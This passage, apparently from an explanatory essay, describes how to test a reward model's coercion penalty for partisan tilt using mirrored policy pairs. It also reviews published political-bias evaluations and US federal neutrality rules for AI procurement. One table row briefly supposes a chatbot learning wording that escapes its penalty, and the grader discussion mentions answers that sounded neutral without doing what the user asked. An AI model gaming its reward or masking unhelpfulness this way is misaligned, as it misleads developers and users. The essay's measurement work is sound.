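Next, the developer has the reward model score every policy three times, once with no sponsor named, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one. This is cheap because it needs no new raters. It produces two measurements:

aim gap = average of (C of the left's policy − C of the right's policy), with no sponsor named

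cue gap = average of (C with a Democratic sponsor − C with a Republican sponsor), for the same policy

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error for the aim gap is about 0.04 with 100 pairs and about 0.02 with 400. With the values used earlier for the vaccine and flag rules (a penalty weight, λ, of 0.5 and a β of 0.1), a difference of 0.04 in C moves a recommendation from 50% to about 45%. A few hundred pairs are therefore enough to find a gap that would matter. The developer should also report gaps by topic, because a model that scores the left's gun laws and the right's drug laws too harshly could have an average gap of zero.

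The last and most expensive step is to train two chatbots that are identical except that λ is zero for one of them, preferably several times each because training varies by chance. Both chatbots then answer the same questions, such as how a school board should raise vaccination rates or get more pupils to salute the flag, and the developer counts how often each recommends the compulsory measure. In the earlier 70–30 example with soft labels, endorsement fell from 88% to 52% for the vaccine rule and from 88% to 25% for the flag rule, so it fell 27 points more for the flag rule. With a balanced pool, the two falls were equal.

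Percentage points are misleading when the starting rates differ, so it is better to compare odds. A fall from 50% to 40% cuts the odds of a recommendation by a third, while a fall from 12% to 2% cuts them by about 85%.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Penalties match until a sponsor is named | The reward model has learned to associate party names with coercion |
| Penalties differ even with no sponsor named | Raters judged policies by their aims, or the pairs differ in a way the checkers missed |
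| Penalties match but advice shifts unevenly | The ordinary score, H, favours one side's policies, or the chatbot has learned to avoid a subject |
| Penalties differ but advice barely shifts | λ is too small to matter, or the chatbot has learned wording that escapes the penalty |
| Penalties match and advice shifts evenly | The penalty is even on these policies, though not necessarily on policies without a mirror |

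When penalties differ with no sponsor named, the original labels can help explain why. If both factions called the same policy in a pair more coercive, the two policies probably weren't well matched. If each faction called the other side's policy more coercive, the reward model has probably learned the political views of whoever supplied most of the labels.

A penalty can favour one side and still produce even advice if the chatbot leaned the other way before the developer added it. Suppose the chatbot recommended the vaccine rule 88% of the time and the flag rule 60% of the time, and the penalty brought both down to 50%. The penalty lowered support for the vaccine rule more, but the result might look like a success to users, who see only the advice. It would be safer to fix the two biases separately, because they may not cancel out in the next version of the chatbot.

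### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias that partly resemble this one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in which a user asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

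Anthropic also counted how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of answers. To check its grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. High agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate, however. Anthropic's grader and GPT-5 had the same instructions but still understood "even-handed" differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

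OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for faults such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, or covering only one side. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Among OpenAI's older models, the worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

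Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, complained that OpenAI never defines bias. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI lists five measurable faults, which is a kind of definition. But those faults concern manner and coverage, so a chatbot could avoid all of them and still recommend one party's policies more often.

All these models are more than a year old. For newer ones, The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no information on how many pairs the score was based on, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 mirrored pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and an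 outside AI judge rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

These scores don't show which side the uneven pairs favour. If 95% of 1,350 pairs are even-handed, about 68 are not, and all 68 could favour the same side. Anthropic's pairs also compare a policy with its opposite, whereas a test for a coercion penalty has to compare it with a different policy that uses the same force. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against vaccine mandates, and for and against compulsory salutes, yet advise a school board to adopt only the mandate.

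Another difficulty is that opposing questions may not both call for force. In OpenAI's charged questions about the border, the conservative asks why the country doesn't use the military, while the liberal criticizes the funding of border "militarization", so only the conservative is asking for more force. A coercion penalty would tend to make a chatbot resist the conservative's proposal but not the liberal's complaint, and a grader could well mark that as political bias. Whether it is bias depends on the standard, since the chatbot might resist a liberal's proposal to use force just as firmly.

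Neither company reported training a model with and without a particular part of its reward, so their results can't show what a penalty would add. A developer could still adapt Anthropic's open-source test, instead of building a new one, by replacing essays with requests for a recommendation.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing or making a choice in lower-profile contests, including ballot measures. Ballot measures often concern taxes, housing bonds and land use, so a test built mainly on national controversies would miss many of the questions where a coercion penalty could influence a vote.

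### What the US government requires

The federal government has neutrality rules for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under these rules, language models must be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

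Under Vought's memo, every new contract for a language model must include these principles, and agencies must be able to terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. At a minimum, vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

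Agencies have been applying the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates on 20 October and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has loosened some of the wording in its AI contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgments, and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy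 for new contracts*). But the government may test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time, and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

None of these documents defines neutrality precisely enough to settle whether a coercion penalty complies. A developer who trained a model to treat taxes as theft would clearly be encoding an ideological judgment. A developer whose rater pool happened to lean 70–30 might say the tilt was unintentional, but that excuse would be weaker if it had run the test, found the tilt and sold the model anyway. The exception for judgments that users can readily see gives developers a reason to publish their definitions of coercion.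 The rules cover only federal purchases, so they don't protect a town official who uses a consumer chatbot.

The executive order also has a neutrality problem. As Harper quotes it, the order forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DEI is the only dogma named in that passage, and the president's opponents mostly support it. A defender can say that DEI is just an example of a general rule. Vought's summary of the principle omits the example, which brings it closer to the mirrored-case standard.

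### Is neutrality possible, and would it be desirable?

Some people think that no penalty could be neutral, and coercion is a good example for them. A definition based on rights requires a view about who owns pre-tax income, and one based on force penalises laws that many people consider plainly just. A developer can't avoid favouring a side by doing nothing, either. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a country that has been selling food to one of two nations at war. If it continues, it helps that nation fight, and if it stops, it helps the enemy. Similarly, a chatbot that avoids recommending new laws helps whoever likes the old ones. Anthropic, which trains its models to be even-handed, wrote in its 2025 evaluation that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

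The usual reply is that neutrality comes in degrees. Raz thought so himself, and Jillian Fisher and colleagues built on this in a 2025 paper arguing that political neutrality in AI is impossible but can be approximated. Nobody can draw a perfectly fair map of electoral districts, but a map that gives one party ten of thirteen seats on about half the vote is less fair than one that gives it seven. In the same way, a penalty that deducts 27 more points from one side's rule than from its mirror image is less neutral than one that deducts the same from both. One good reason to try is Anthropic's argument that a model which favours some views, openly or subtly, fails to respect users' independence and their ability to form their own judgments. This failure matters more when one company's model advises people in thousands of towns.

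The reply works well against gross bias, but less well once the remaining disagreement is about the standard itself. A developer who has reduced the aim gap to zero still has to decide whether it is fair to flag 12 of X's proposals and 6 of Y's, and measurement can't settle that. Being neutral between factions also means being neutral between their current beliefs, so if one party becomes more willing to use soldiers against civilians, a developer who aims for equal approval has to adjust the standard to accommodate that.

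This leads to the view that a developer should stop claiming neutrality and openly defend one account of coercion. The best argument for this view is that the penalty was meant to catch wrongs that raters approve of. A penalty neutral between the parties of 1927 might have allowed compulsory sterilisation, but a developer publicly committed to treating any operation on an unwilling person as coercive would have penalised it whatever the parties thought. Publishing the definition also lets people object to it, and users who reject it can discount the advice, as readers do with a newspaper whose politics they know.

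The comparison with newspapers is limited because readers can usually buy a rival paper with different politics, while a few companies supply most of the leading chatbots, and few users will look up how a company defines coercion. A company that felt free to choose its own definition could also choose one that suited its owners, such as one that treats regulation of AI companies as coercive.

A developer who defends one account of coercion can still test for bias, and has good reason to do both. The published definition states which features of a policy should count, such as force, penalties and the lack of a way out. The mirrored pairs then show whether the reward model responds only to those features or also to whose cause the policy serves. If the definition counts excluding a child from school as a penalty, the reward model should give the vaccine rule and the flag rule the same score,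 and anyone with access to the model can check whether it does.
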